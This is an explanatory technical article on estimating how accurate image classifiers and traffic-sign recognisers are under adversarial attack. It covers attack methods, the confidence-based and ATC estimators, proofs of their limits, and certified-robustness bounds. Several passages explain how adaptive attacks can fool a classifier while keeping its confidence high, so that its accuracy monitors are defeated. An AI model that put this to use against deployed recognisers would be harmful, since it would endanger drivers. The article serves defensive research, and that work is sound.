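# Estimating the accuracy of image classifiers and traffic-sign recognisers on adversarial inputs

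## How a sign recogniser's accuracy can fall without anyone seeing it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks trained on images that people have labelled. Traffic-sign recognition (TSR), the car function that finds and reads signs in camera images, contains such a classifier and supports speed-limit warnings and similar driver aids. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use a windscreen camera for TSR.

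Before release, engineers measure a classifier's true accuracy, the share of a given set of inputs it labels correctly, by comparing its answers with the right labels. On the road nobody supplies the right labels, so true accuracy is unknown. It can fall a long way on adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier misread them, usually while a person still reads them correctly. Researchers have built monitors that use the classifier's outputs, its internals or the image to predict whether an answer is right. It is still unclear whether those predictions track true accuracy on adversarial inputs.

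### From camera frame to sign reading

A TSR pipeline usually starts with a detector, a network that draws boxes around the signs in a camera frame. The software cuts out each box and passes the crop to a classifier, which names the sign. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes a simple version of this design, in which a compact second network sorts the crops into 35 classes. Other systems detect and classify in a single network, which is faster but can be less accurate.

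A moving car's camera captures the same sign in many frames, and a pipeline can combine them. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that following a sign from frame to frame recovers some signs that the detector misses in single frames because of blur or an obstruction. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a system that keeps the last five labels for each sign it is tracking. The system locks a label once it is frequent enough in that window and the classifier's average confidence in it is high enough. Only repeated and more confident evidence for a different label can then displace it. On their night-time video from Indian roads, this step raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Production cars seem to retain signs for longer, since Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected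 sign until the car has passed it.

Most attack studies leave out nearly all of this and test only which class the classifier assigns to a ready-made crop. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) found that attacks on classification still outnumbered attacks on detection, and that the work on classification had kept to two image collections, the American LISA set and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). GTSRB holds over 50,000 cropped photographs of signs in 43 classes, from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. Each photograph comes with a class label only, so the set is suitable only for classification. Classifying its clean images is also nearly a solved problem. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) reports accuracies between 96.06%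 and 99.43% for eight different networks trained on it. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces a shift to newer collections such as TT100K and MTSD, which contain whole street scenes with small signs and cluttered backgrounds, but much of the evidence on monitors comes from crops.

That limits what the evidence can show about a car. One misread crop may do no harm if four neighbouring frames outvote it. But an attack can also hide a sign from the detector, so that the classifier receives no crop and produces no answer for a monitor to check.

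### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Take $n$ images with right labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and write $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's answer to image $i$. Accuracy on this set is

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i],$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The figure belongs to a classifier and a set of images together. The same network can have one accuracy on dry signs at noon and quite another in rain at night.

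To reach an answer, the network computes a raw score $z_k$ for every class $k$ and converts the scores into the softmax output, a list of positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the answer, and that largest number is the confidence.

A classifier's confidence sometimes matches its probability of being right. A classifier is calibrated on a set of images if, for every value $c$, a share $c$ of the answers with confidence $c$ are right, so that nine in ten of the answers at 0.9 are correct. Its mean confidence on those images then equals its accuracy, so one could estimate accuracy without labels. But calibration, like accuracy, holds for a particular set of images. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which engineers fit on labelled data. Shao, Yang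 and Ren (2020) write in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring* that such corrections do not carry over well to unfamiliar or adversarial images.

### What an attacker can change and know

A digital attack alters pixel values directly. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attack may make, often the largest change to any one pixel. Gasimov's bachelor thesis, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Karlsruhe, 2026), gives the standard budget as 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 3% of the scale. Its experiments allow 0.1, roughly three times as much. Such differences are common, so comparing two figures for accuracy under attack is of little use without checking the budgets.

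Physical attacks use stickers, printed posters or even shadows on the sign. A person can often see them, and they are limited by the area they cover or by how well they pass for graffiti or dirt.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the error. A black-box attacker has neither and may see only the classifier's outputs. One common black-box method is to build or borrow a substitute network, attack that, and hope the altered image also fools the real target. Wang and colleagues regard the black-box setting as the realistic one for production cars, because carmakers do not publish their systems. An attacker may also know everything about the classifier but nothing about the monitor running alongside it. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the monitor or other defence as well as the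 classifier, which makes it a much harder test.

Four digital attacks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) aims to raise the classifier's error as far as a single step within the budget allows.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same aim but takes many small steps, and so usually gets further.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries an image across the nearest boundary between two classes.
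- AutoAttack bundles several attacks that need no hand-tuning, and aims to show how low accuracy can really go, so that a defence does not look strong merely because someone attacked it badly.

DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, whereas PGD can keep increasing the error well past that point. A monitor that works on images from one attack may therefore fail on images from the other.

### Wrong, tampered with, or merely unfamiliar

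Papers in this area use overlapping names for procedures with different purposes. A correctness monitor assesses whether a classification is right after the classifier has made it. An adversarial detector assesses whether someone has tampered with the image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector assesses whether the image is unlike the training data. An accuracy estimate is a single figure for a whole batch of images, calculated without labelling all of them.

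A classifier can still be right about a sign that has been tampered with. When Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner attacked an image of a stop sign, one of their networks, MobileNetV2, still classified it as a stop sign with about 86% confidence, almost the same as before. An adversarial detector should raise an alarm in this case, but a correctness monitor should not. When the classifier gets an untouched sign wrong, only the correctness monitor should raise an alarm. Such errors occur even in easy collections. The best network in that study on GTSRB, with 99.43% accuracy, misclassified about 70 of some 12,600 untouched test images. Anyone who grades an adversarial detector on whether it catches wrong answers will mark it down in both cases, even though it responded correctly.

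When a sign is covered in heavy snow, only the OOD detector should raise an alarm, because the image looks unlike the training data but nobody has tampered with it and the classifier may well read it correctly. Gasimov treats adversarial images as a special kind of OOD data. This is reasonable as a starting point, but an attack with a small budget changes an image very little, so an OOD detector can easily pass it as normal. If a sign belongs to a class missing from the classifier's list, no available answer is right. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, count every answer to such a sign as unsafe, which makes an alarm correct by definition.

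Ferreira and colleagues also sensibly score each alarm twice, once on whether the image really was OOD and once on whether the alarm cancelled a wrong answer. If the classifier misreads an ordinary image and the monitor flags it, the alarm counts as a mistake on the first score and a success on the second. Many published results report only the first score, and readers cannot infer the second from it.

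The difference between a correctness monitor and an accuracy estimate is more a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 signs out of 100, and a monitor flags 10 signs, all of them ones that the classifier read correctly. Counting the unflagged signs gives an accuracy estimate of 90%, which is exactly right, yet every alarm was false and every real error went through. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. (Rare attacks can disappear in an average for a related reason, since a handful of misread signs hardly moves it.)

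Ferreira and colleagues group monitors by whether they examine the input image, the activity of the network's inner layers, or only the output. Output monitors are the easiest to add because they need no access to the network's interior. But they depend on the numbers that an attack distorts, which is Gasimov's main objection to them.

### Why the fall goes unseen

People use a classifier because labelling by hand is expensive, as Shao and colleagues point out, so the labels that would expose an error are usually missing. Other parts of the car do little to reveal these errors. A lidar can confirm that there is an obstacle ahead, but Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner note that it cannot make up for a misread sign, because reading the sign depends on the camera image.

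The engineers do have the accuracy from the test set, but that number doesn't change when accuracy on the road falls. The two can differ widely even without an attacker. Mishra and colleagues compared the results of three published TSR systems on selected still images with their results on every frame of the videos the stills came from. Accuracy dropped from 83.89% to 63.03% for one system, from 89.70% to 72.90% for another and from 88.38% to 68.59% for the third. The camera and the routes were the same, and the main difference was that the still images excluded frames with severe glare or blur. (These figures count missed signs as errors, so they reflect the detector's mistakes as well as the classifier's.) Deliberate attacks can also lower accuracy. According to Gasimov, networks that match human accuracy on standard traffic-sign benchmarks become much less reliable under a targeted attack.

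A classifier can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, so its confidence may not reveal a fall in accuracy. Suppose a classifier has three classes, stop, yield and 30 km/h, and gives a stop sign raw scores of 5, 1 and 1. The softmax output is about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. If an attack changes the scores to 1, 1 and 5, the classifier answers 30 km/h, again with a confidence of about 0.96.

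Real networks vary in how confident they are when an attack fools them. In tests by Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, a network called CNN-STN read a clean stop sign correctly with 91% confidence, but after a visible attack misread it as a 45 speed limit with 99.99% confidence. Another network, ResNet18, made the same mistake under a less conspicuous attack, but its confidence fell from about 90% to 31%, so a simple confidence threshold would have caught the error. These results come from single images, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how often each occurs.

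Shao and colleagues averaged confidence and accuracy over thousands of images. On clean German traffic signs, their classifier had a mean confidence of 98.95%, close to its true accuracy of 97.34%. On a second set, in which DeepFool had altered half the images, mean confidence was 91.76% and true accuracy was 42.91%. Mean confidence fell by only about 7 points while accuracy fell by 54, so someone monitoring mean confidence alone would have seen what looked like a slight decline in performance.

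Combining frames can make the recogniser's output look even more stable. Mishra and colleagues measure how consistently their system labels a sign from one frame to the next, and they warn that a system which always gives the same wrong label scores 100% on this measure. If an attack fools the classifier in enough frames for the wrong label to lock, the locking rule will keep that label despite later correct readings, unless those are clearly more confident, and a driver would see a stable display.

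### How to score a monitor

Most monitors give each image a score. Researchers commonly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the score separates two kinds of case. The AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A correctness monitor can have a good AUROC and still give a bad accuracy estimate. Suppose it gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three right answers and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we count every answer with a score of 0.5 or more as right, all five pass and the estimated accuracy is 100%, although the true accuracy is 60%. Halving all the scores leaves the ranking and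 the AUROC unchanged, but then no answer passes and the estimate is 0%. The estimate depends on where the threshold lies relative to the scores, and an attack can shift the scores.

The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) is computed for one kind of case, called the positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. It is easy to misread because its chance level is the share of positives in the data, not 0.5. In the example with five answers, the AUPR is 0.92 against a chance level of 0.6 if the right answers are the positives, and 0.83 against 0.4 if the wrong answers are. An AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which cases are the positives and how common they are, and comparing AUPRs between a clean set and an attacked one is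 risky.

An accuracy estimate does not strictly need a monitor at all. One can label a random sample of $n$ images and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is $p$, the result scatters around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Shao and colleagues tried this on their attacked set of 30,000 images, where $p$ was 0.4291. A 1% sample is 300 images, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Over 100 repeated samples, their estimates ranged from 35.3% to 49.0%. Those extremes are between two and three standard errors from the true value, about as expected for 100 draws. A 10% sample takes ten times the labelling and reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, a little under a third of its earlier size, and the estimates then ranged from 41.0% to 44.6%.

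## What theory says about estimating accuracy without labels

A 10% sample of that attacked set requires labelling 3,000 images, and the next batch from the road would need its own sample. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy on a new batch without labelling any of it. Their methods use the classifier, the unlabelled images and a labelled reference set collected earlier. Most of this work is about accidental changes, such as blur, a new camera or unfamiliar kinds of object. Each method assumes something about how the new images differ from the reference set, and an attacker can make that assumption false.

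### Estimators that work from the classifier's outputs

The simplest estimator is average confidence, the classifier's mean confidence on the new batch. It is correct if the classifier is calibrated on that batch. Difference of confidence instead starts from the accuracy on the reference set and adds the change in mean confidence. If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 97% mean confidence on the reference set, and its mean confidence on the new batch is 92%, the estimate is 85%. This method doesn't require the classifier to be calibrated, but it assumes that accuracy falls by as much as mean confidence.

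Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging confidences. It has two steps:

1. On the reference set, find the threshold $t$ for which the share of images with confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy. If the classifier is right on 80% of the images, $t$ lies just above the least confident fifth.
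2. On the new batch, report the share of images with confidence above the same $t$.

The number of images above the threshold must match the number that the classifier reads correctly, but they need not be the same images. ATC assumes that the two numbers still match on the new batch. Garg and colleagues admit that the new batch may in principle need a different threshold, and they present the success of the old one as an empirical finding. They prove that ATC works in an artificial two-class problem where the only change is how often a misleading feature agrees with the right label. In the same problem, ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data.

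Another approach is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the rate at which they disagree as the estimated error rate. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) traces the idea to Nakkiran and Bansal, who trained identical networks on separate samples of one dataset and found a linear relation between disagreement and accuracy. The method assumes that the disagreement rate is close to the error rate of a single network, and it does not detect mistakes that both networks make in the same way.

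Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine confidence with the spread of the answers over the classes. Their reasoning is that a classifier which has lost its way often gives a few classes far too many of the images, and may do so confidently. The score that performed best in their comparison is the nuclear norm. Stack the softmax outputs of $n$ images into a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column for each of the $k$ classes. The nuclear norm $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in independent directions, and the score is

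$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With the 43 classes of GTSRB and a large batch, fully confident predictions score 1 if they are spread evenly over the classes and $1/\sqrt{43}$, or 0.15, if they are all for one class. Completely undecided outputs score $1/43$, or 0.02. The score therefore works best when the signs are spread fairly evenly over the classes, and Deng and colleagues warn that severe class imbalance can hurt scores of this type. This is a problem for a car on a motorway, where most signs may be speed limits.

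The nuclear norm also cannot detect a systematic exchange of labels. If an attack makes the classifier read every "80" as "30" and every "30" as "80" with unchanged confidence, two columns of the matrix swap and the singular values stay the same. Deng and colleagues judge the score by how well it correlates with accuracy over many test sets, and converting it into an accuracy estimate requires a line fitted on labelled sets. Garg and colleagues tested such a line for difference of confidence. On kinds of object that were new to the classifier, the line reduced the average estimation error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC reached 10.22 without one.

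ATC does well on accidental changes. The table gives average absolute errors, in percentage points, from the main comparison by Garg and colleagues, after temperature scaling on the reference set. The ATC column uses negative entropy instead of confidence. Negative entropy measures how concentrated the whole softmax output is.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
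|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images and artistic renditions | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| MNIST classifier on other digit collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 3.50 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

An error of 0.8 points would be good enough for most purposes, but an error of 18 points would not, and the only change in that row was to unfamiliar varieties of the classifier's usual classes. None of the changes in this comparison is an attack, and neither are the night-time, rain and unusual traffic that Deng and colleagues use to motivate their work. Shao and colleagues did test average confidence under attack, and it was 49 points too high on their half-altered set of signs.

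### A thousand signs, a hundred of them altered

An invented example shows when each estimator fails. A classifier has 95% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on clean signs. It receives 1,000 signs, of which an attacker has altered 100 chosen at random, and it misreads every altered sign. It reads 855 of the other 900 correctly, so its true accuracy is 85.5%.

If the altered signs get a confidence of 0.55, average confidence is

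$$\frac{900\times 0.95+100\times 0.55}{1000}=91.0\%.$$

Suppose that the ATC threshold is 0.70, that 95% of clean signs score above it, and that a second network disagrees with the first on 5% of clean signs. In the first case below, the attack leaves the first network's confidence on the altered signs at 0.55 and does not fool the second network. In the second case, the attack raises that confidence to 0.99 and both networks give the same wrong answer. The ATC accuracy estimate is then 95.4%, slightly above the figure for clean signs.

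| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Average confidence | 91.0% | 95.4% |
| Difference of confidence | 91.0% | 95.4% |
| ATC | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| Agreement of two networks | 85.5% | 95.5% |

ATC and agreement estimate accuracy exactly under the weak attack, which is an advantage over average confidence. Under the strong attack, their estimates don't reflect any of the drop in accuracy.

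Training can make the weak case more common. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) compares two ways of training on attacked images, using photographs of house numbers and a budget of 0.03. For each photograph, it takes the adversarial image from any of its attacks that the classifier labels with the most confidence. After ordinary adversarial training, the classifier's confidence on these images was only slightly lower than before. The modified training lowered confidence on most of them enough for a threshold to separate them from clean images. This is encouraging for ATC, but the evidence covers only the attacks tested.

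An attacker can also make an accurate classifier appear inaccurate. If a small change lowers the confidence on all 1,000 signs to 0.60 without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 95%, but the estimate from average confidence is 60% and the estimate from ATC is 0%. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that such an attack could force an operator to take a working system out of service.

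They also measured how far attacks can distort confidence without changing any answers. They used the calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For a standard ImageNet classifier, an attack with a budget of 2/255 raised the calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. The attack lowered the probability of the right label, which made the classifier less confident in its right answers and tended to make it more confident in its wrong ones. Adversarial training reduced the effect considerably, but another variant of the attack still raised the calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%.

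When average confidence is used to estimate accuracy, its error can be smaller than the calibration error, because overconfidence on some inputs offsets underconfidence on others. If a classifier gives 80 right answers with confidence 0.5 and 20 wrong ones with confidence 0.9, its calibration error is 58 points. Its mean confidence is 58% and its accuracy is 80%, so the estimate is off by only 22 points.

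### Two batches with the same outputs

Could a better formula cope with the strong attack? If it uses nothing except the softmax outputs, it cannot, and the proof is short.

1. Batch A holds 100 honest "80" signs. The classifier reads them all correctly, so its accuracy is 100%.
2. Batch B holds 100 "30" signs. An attacker has altered each one so that it yields exactly the same softmax output as one of the signs in batch A. The classifier answers "80" every time, and its accuracy is 0%.
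3. The monitor receives identical numbers for the two batches, so it returns the same estimate $m$ for both.
4. Its error is $1-m$ on batch A and $m$ on batch B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 points or more.

The best possible answer is 50% for both batches, which is useless. Larger batches do not help, since the argument holds for any number of signs. Learning the monitor's formula from past data does not help either, because the past data are the same in both cases. If the monitor adds randomness to its estimate, its average errors on the two batches still sum to at least 1.

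In practice, the outputs for the two batches may not match exactly, but the error can be almost as large when they nearly match. If the two estimates differ by at most $\delta$, the larger error is at least $(1-\delta)/2$. For example, an estimate that changes by 10 points between the batches is still wrong by at least 45 points on one of them. The bound is smaller for a partial attack, which lowers accuracy by less. In the thousand-sign example, suppose the altered signs give the same outputs as the honest signs they replace. Accuracy is then either 95% or 85.5%, and the larger error is at least half the difference, 4.75 points.

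Step 2 can be disputed, because whether the attacker can reach those outputs within the budget depends on the classifier. A second network makes this harder, because the attack must then reproduce two sets of outputs at once.

### What the image and fresh labels add

Step 3 fails if the monitor also receives the images. A person can see that batch B consists of pictures of "30" signs, so the monitor's inputs differ between the batches and it can return different estimates. Those estimates may not be accurate, and later sections describe experiments with monitors that examine the image.

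Garg and colleagues prove a more general limit that applies even when the images are available. Suppose someone knows everything about the reference data, including the labels, and the exact distribution of the new images. They can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if their assumptions also fix how probable each label is for each new image. But anyone who knows those probabilities can build the best possible classifier. For traffic signs, this means that a monitor that can always determine from a picture whether "80" is the right answer is already close to being able to read the sign.

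Two common assumptions fix these probabilities. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the probability of each label given an image does not. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the same unlabelled data. In an invented example, a recogniser labels a sign "80" if its first digit looks closed and "30" otherwise. This digit looks closed on 90% of the 80s and 30% of the 30s. On a reference set with equal numbers of each, it looks closed on 60% of the signs and accuracy is 80%. In the new batch, it looks closed on 78%.

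- If label shift is the cause, four in five of the new signs are 80s, and accuracy is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.7=86\%$.
- Under covariate shift, 75% of the closed-looking signs are still 80s and 87.5% of the rest are still 30s. Accuracy is $0.78\times0.75+0.22\times0.875=77.75\%$.

Nothing in the unlabelled batch shows which figure is right.

Covariate shift seems plausible for altered signs, because a picture of a "30" sign still shows a "30" sign after somebody changes its pixels. The standard estimate under covariate shift reweights the reference images until they resemble the new batch, which requires every kind of image in the new batch to occur in the reference set too. Adversarial images generally do not, so the reference set has no matching images to reweight.

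Step 3 also fails if fresh labels are available. A single label is enough to tell the two batches apart, because the classifier's answer matches the label in batch A but not in batch B. The label must come from the batch whose accuracy is being estimated. Shao and colleagues' 2020 accuracy monitor learns from some labels of this kind, and simple random labelling uses only such labels.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine a small number of labels with unlabelled data and the outputs of several classifiers to estimate the classifiers' accuracy. Their method models how the outputs relate to the true class, then infers the probable label of each unlabelled case. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, it reduced the estimation error about fivefold compared with using the labels alone. They tested it on health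 records, text and molecules, but not on attacked images. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. This holds if the labelled cases are a random sample of the attacked batch, but not if they are clean signs collected earlier.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A monitor that can examine the image could take on a less ambitious task than estimating accuracy, which is to reject suspicious signs and treat only the remaining predictions as reliable. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly differ in difficulty by a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if one ignores computing time. Many researchers have assumed that rejection is much easier.

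His detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. For a budget $\varepsilon$, it is robust on a clean image if it classifies that image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Accepting an altered sign and classifying it correctly counts as a success, so the result applies to correctness monitors as well as to adversarial detectors. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

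Tramèr turns such a detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust on at least as many images for a budget of $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image, the new classifier runs the detector and returns its answer if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image.

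The search always finds an image, because the clean original lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from the original. Within that distance the detector correctly classifies every image it accepts, so the resulting label is correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$.

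For a neural network the search would take far too long, so nobody can use the theorem to build a practical classifier. Tramèr used it to check whether published claims were plausible. He converted the results of 14 detectors into the classifier robustness they imply, and for 12 of them the implied robustness was far beyond the best then known. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against attacks of size 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, whereas the best actual classifier reached 30% at that size.

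The usual reason is that the developers tested their detector on a few fixed attacks but not on a good adaptive one. Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose developers reported only an AUROC, because an AUROC gives no useful bound on how often an attack succeeds.

The check would be weak if unlimited computing time made robust classification easy. Tramèr says nobody knows whether it does, but the evidence he cites suggests that training data limits robust classification more than computing time does. His comparison of certified methods, whose accuracy figures are mathematically guaranteed, supports him. A certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

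The proof needs a measure of distance in which two changes of size $\varepsilon/2$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The size of a sticker, counted as a patch of adjoining pixels, lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover sticker attacks on traffic signs.

### Guarantees for a classifier that may abstain

Tramèr's detector handles images one at a time and deals with small changes to them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any images, and still provides a guarantee by using a method that examines the whole batch before answering.

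In their setting, a learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled images. An attacker who knows everything about $h$ then replaces any number of $n$ new images. The learner receives the new batch without labels and decides which images to classify and which to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, repeatedly searches for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training images but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects every new image on which the two disagree, and stops when no such classifier is left.

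The guarantee follows because the true labelling rule is itself one of the possible rivals. If $h$ were wrong on many of the images still accepted, the true rule would disagree with it there while agreeing on the training data, and the algorithm would not have stopped. With high probability, both the share of the batch that the learner accepts and misreads and the share of honest images that it would reject are at most about

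$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family of classifiers can produce.

This gives a lower bound on accuracy without labelling any of the new images. If the learner accepts 900 of 1,000 signs and $\varepsilon^*$ is 8%, it has accepted and misread at most 80 signs (8% of the batch), so $h$ is right on at least 820. However, the learner may reject any number of altered images. If the attacker alters every sign and the learner rejects them all, the lower bound is zero.

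The theory covers only two classes and assumes that some rule in the family labels every image correctly, and that the correct labels are the same in training and in use. The family must also be simple, because $\varepsilon^*$ grows with its VC dimension $d$. With 50,000 training images, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 8% for $d=10$ but 82% for $d=1{,}000$, and the VC dimension of a deep network is normally far larger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some families no method improves on the square-root rate. The result also requires the unlabelled batch, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) stresses.

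A small experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues illustrates why the batch matters. They trained classifiers on eight handwritten letters. For each letter, they took one example that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies, each differing in a single pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. Each copy looks unremarkable alone, but a batch of near-identical images is suspicious. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides separately whether to accept each image, erred on only 0.02% of the ordinary letters it accepted but failed on the copies. (The paper gives SelectiveNet's error on the attacked test set as 76.78%, which cannot be the share among all accepted images because half the set consisted of ordinary letters.) A simplified batch method, which trains a model to tell new images from training images, kept both errors and needless rejections low.

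Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting classifier in a family, which is intractable even for some simple families, so later work looks for methods that run in reasonable time. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) presents efficient algorithms for basic families such as halfspaces, which separate two classes with one flat boundary, and states that its results also apply to adversarial test images. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a fitted polynomial with a filter that rejects few ordinary images.

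Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient learner that judges a batch as a whole can be converted into an efficient one that accepts or rejects single images, even though judging the batch would seem easier. The batch-level learner must either reject all the new data or supply a classifier with low error on them, and it may not reject data that come from the training distribution. The proof makes no assumptions about the distributions.

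A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference, however faint, between the new images and the training images. The conversion accumulates many such differences until it has divided the possible images into regions. It rejects images from regions that contain almost only new data, and answers in regions that the batch-level learner accepted.

The per-image task was already known to be hard, so the batch-level task is hard too, even for halfspaces. An efficient general solution would also solve a problem that has been open in learning theory for decades. Klivans and colleagues do find an efficient method for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for examples it chooses before the new batch arrives. Labels help here as well, even though they don't come from the attacked batch.

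### Floors from certified robustness

The remaining results apply to real networks, but they assume that the attacker can alter an image only within a fixed budget. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) defines a classifier as robustly correct on an image if it gives the right label for every altered version within that budget. Certification methods prove this mathematically, which trying out attacks cannot do because a better attack may exist.

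Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average scores of the leading class and the runner-up under noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32.

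This radius is a straight-line distance over all pixel values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A certificate of 0.32 therefore does not cover the standard 8/255 attack. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the classifier less accurate.

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of a labelled test set that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes its figures as approximate because they are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies and hold only with high probability. For that test set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to $r$, including adaptive attacks. True accuracy may be well above it. The bound applies on the road only if the signs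 there, before any alteration, are like those in the test set.

Certificates can also give a lower bound on accuracy for an unlabelled batch. Suppose the attacker has moved each image by no more than $r$. If the certified radius around a received image is at least $r$, the classifier would have given the same answer for the original. If accuracy on the originals is $a$ and a share $s$ of the received images have such a radius, accuracy on the received images is at least $a-(1-s)$. For example, if $a$ is 95% and $s$ is 80%, accuracy is at least 75%.

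This is consistent with the argument about two batches, because the budget rules out step 2. If a classifier reads a "30" sign correctly, no attack within $r$ can make it read the sign as "80" with a certified radius of $r$. A sticker that exceeds the budget can, and the calculated floor would then be wrong without any warning.

Certified accuracy does not protect a classifier's confidences, because an attack can distort them without changing any answers. Emde and colleagues therefore start from certificates that also give lower and upper bounds on each confidence. Their first measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every right answer has the lowest confidence its bounds allow and every wrong answer has the highest.

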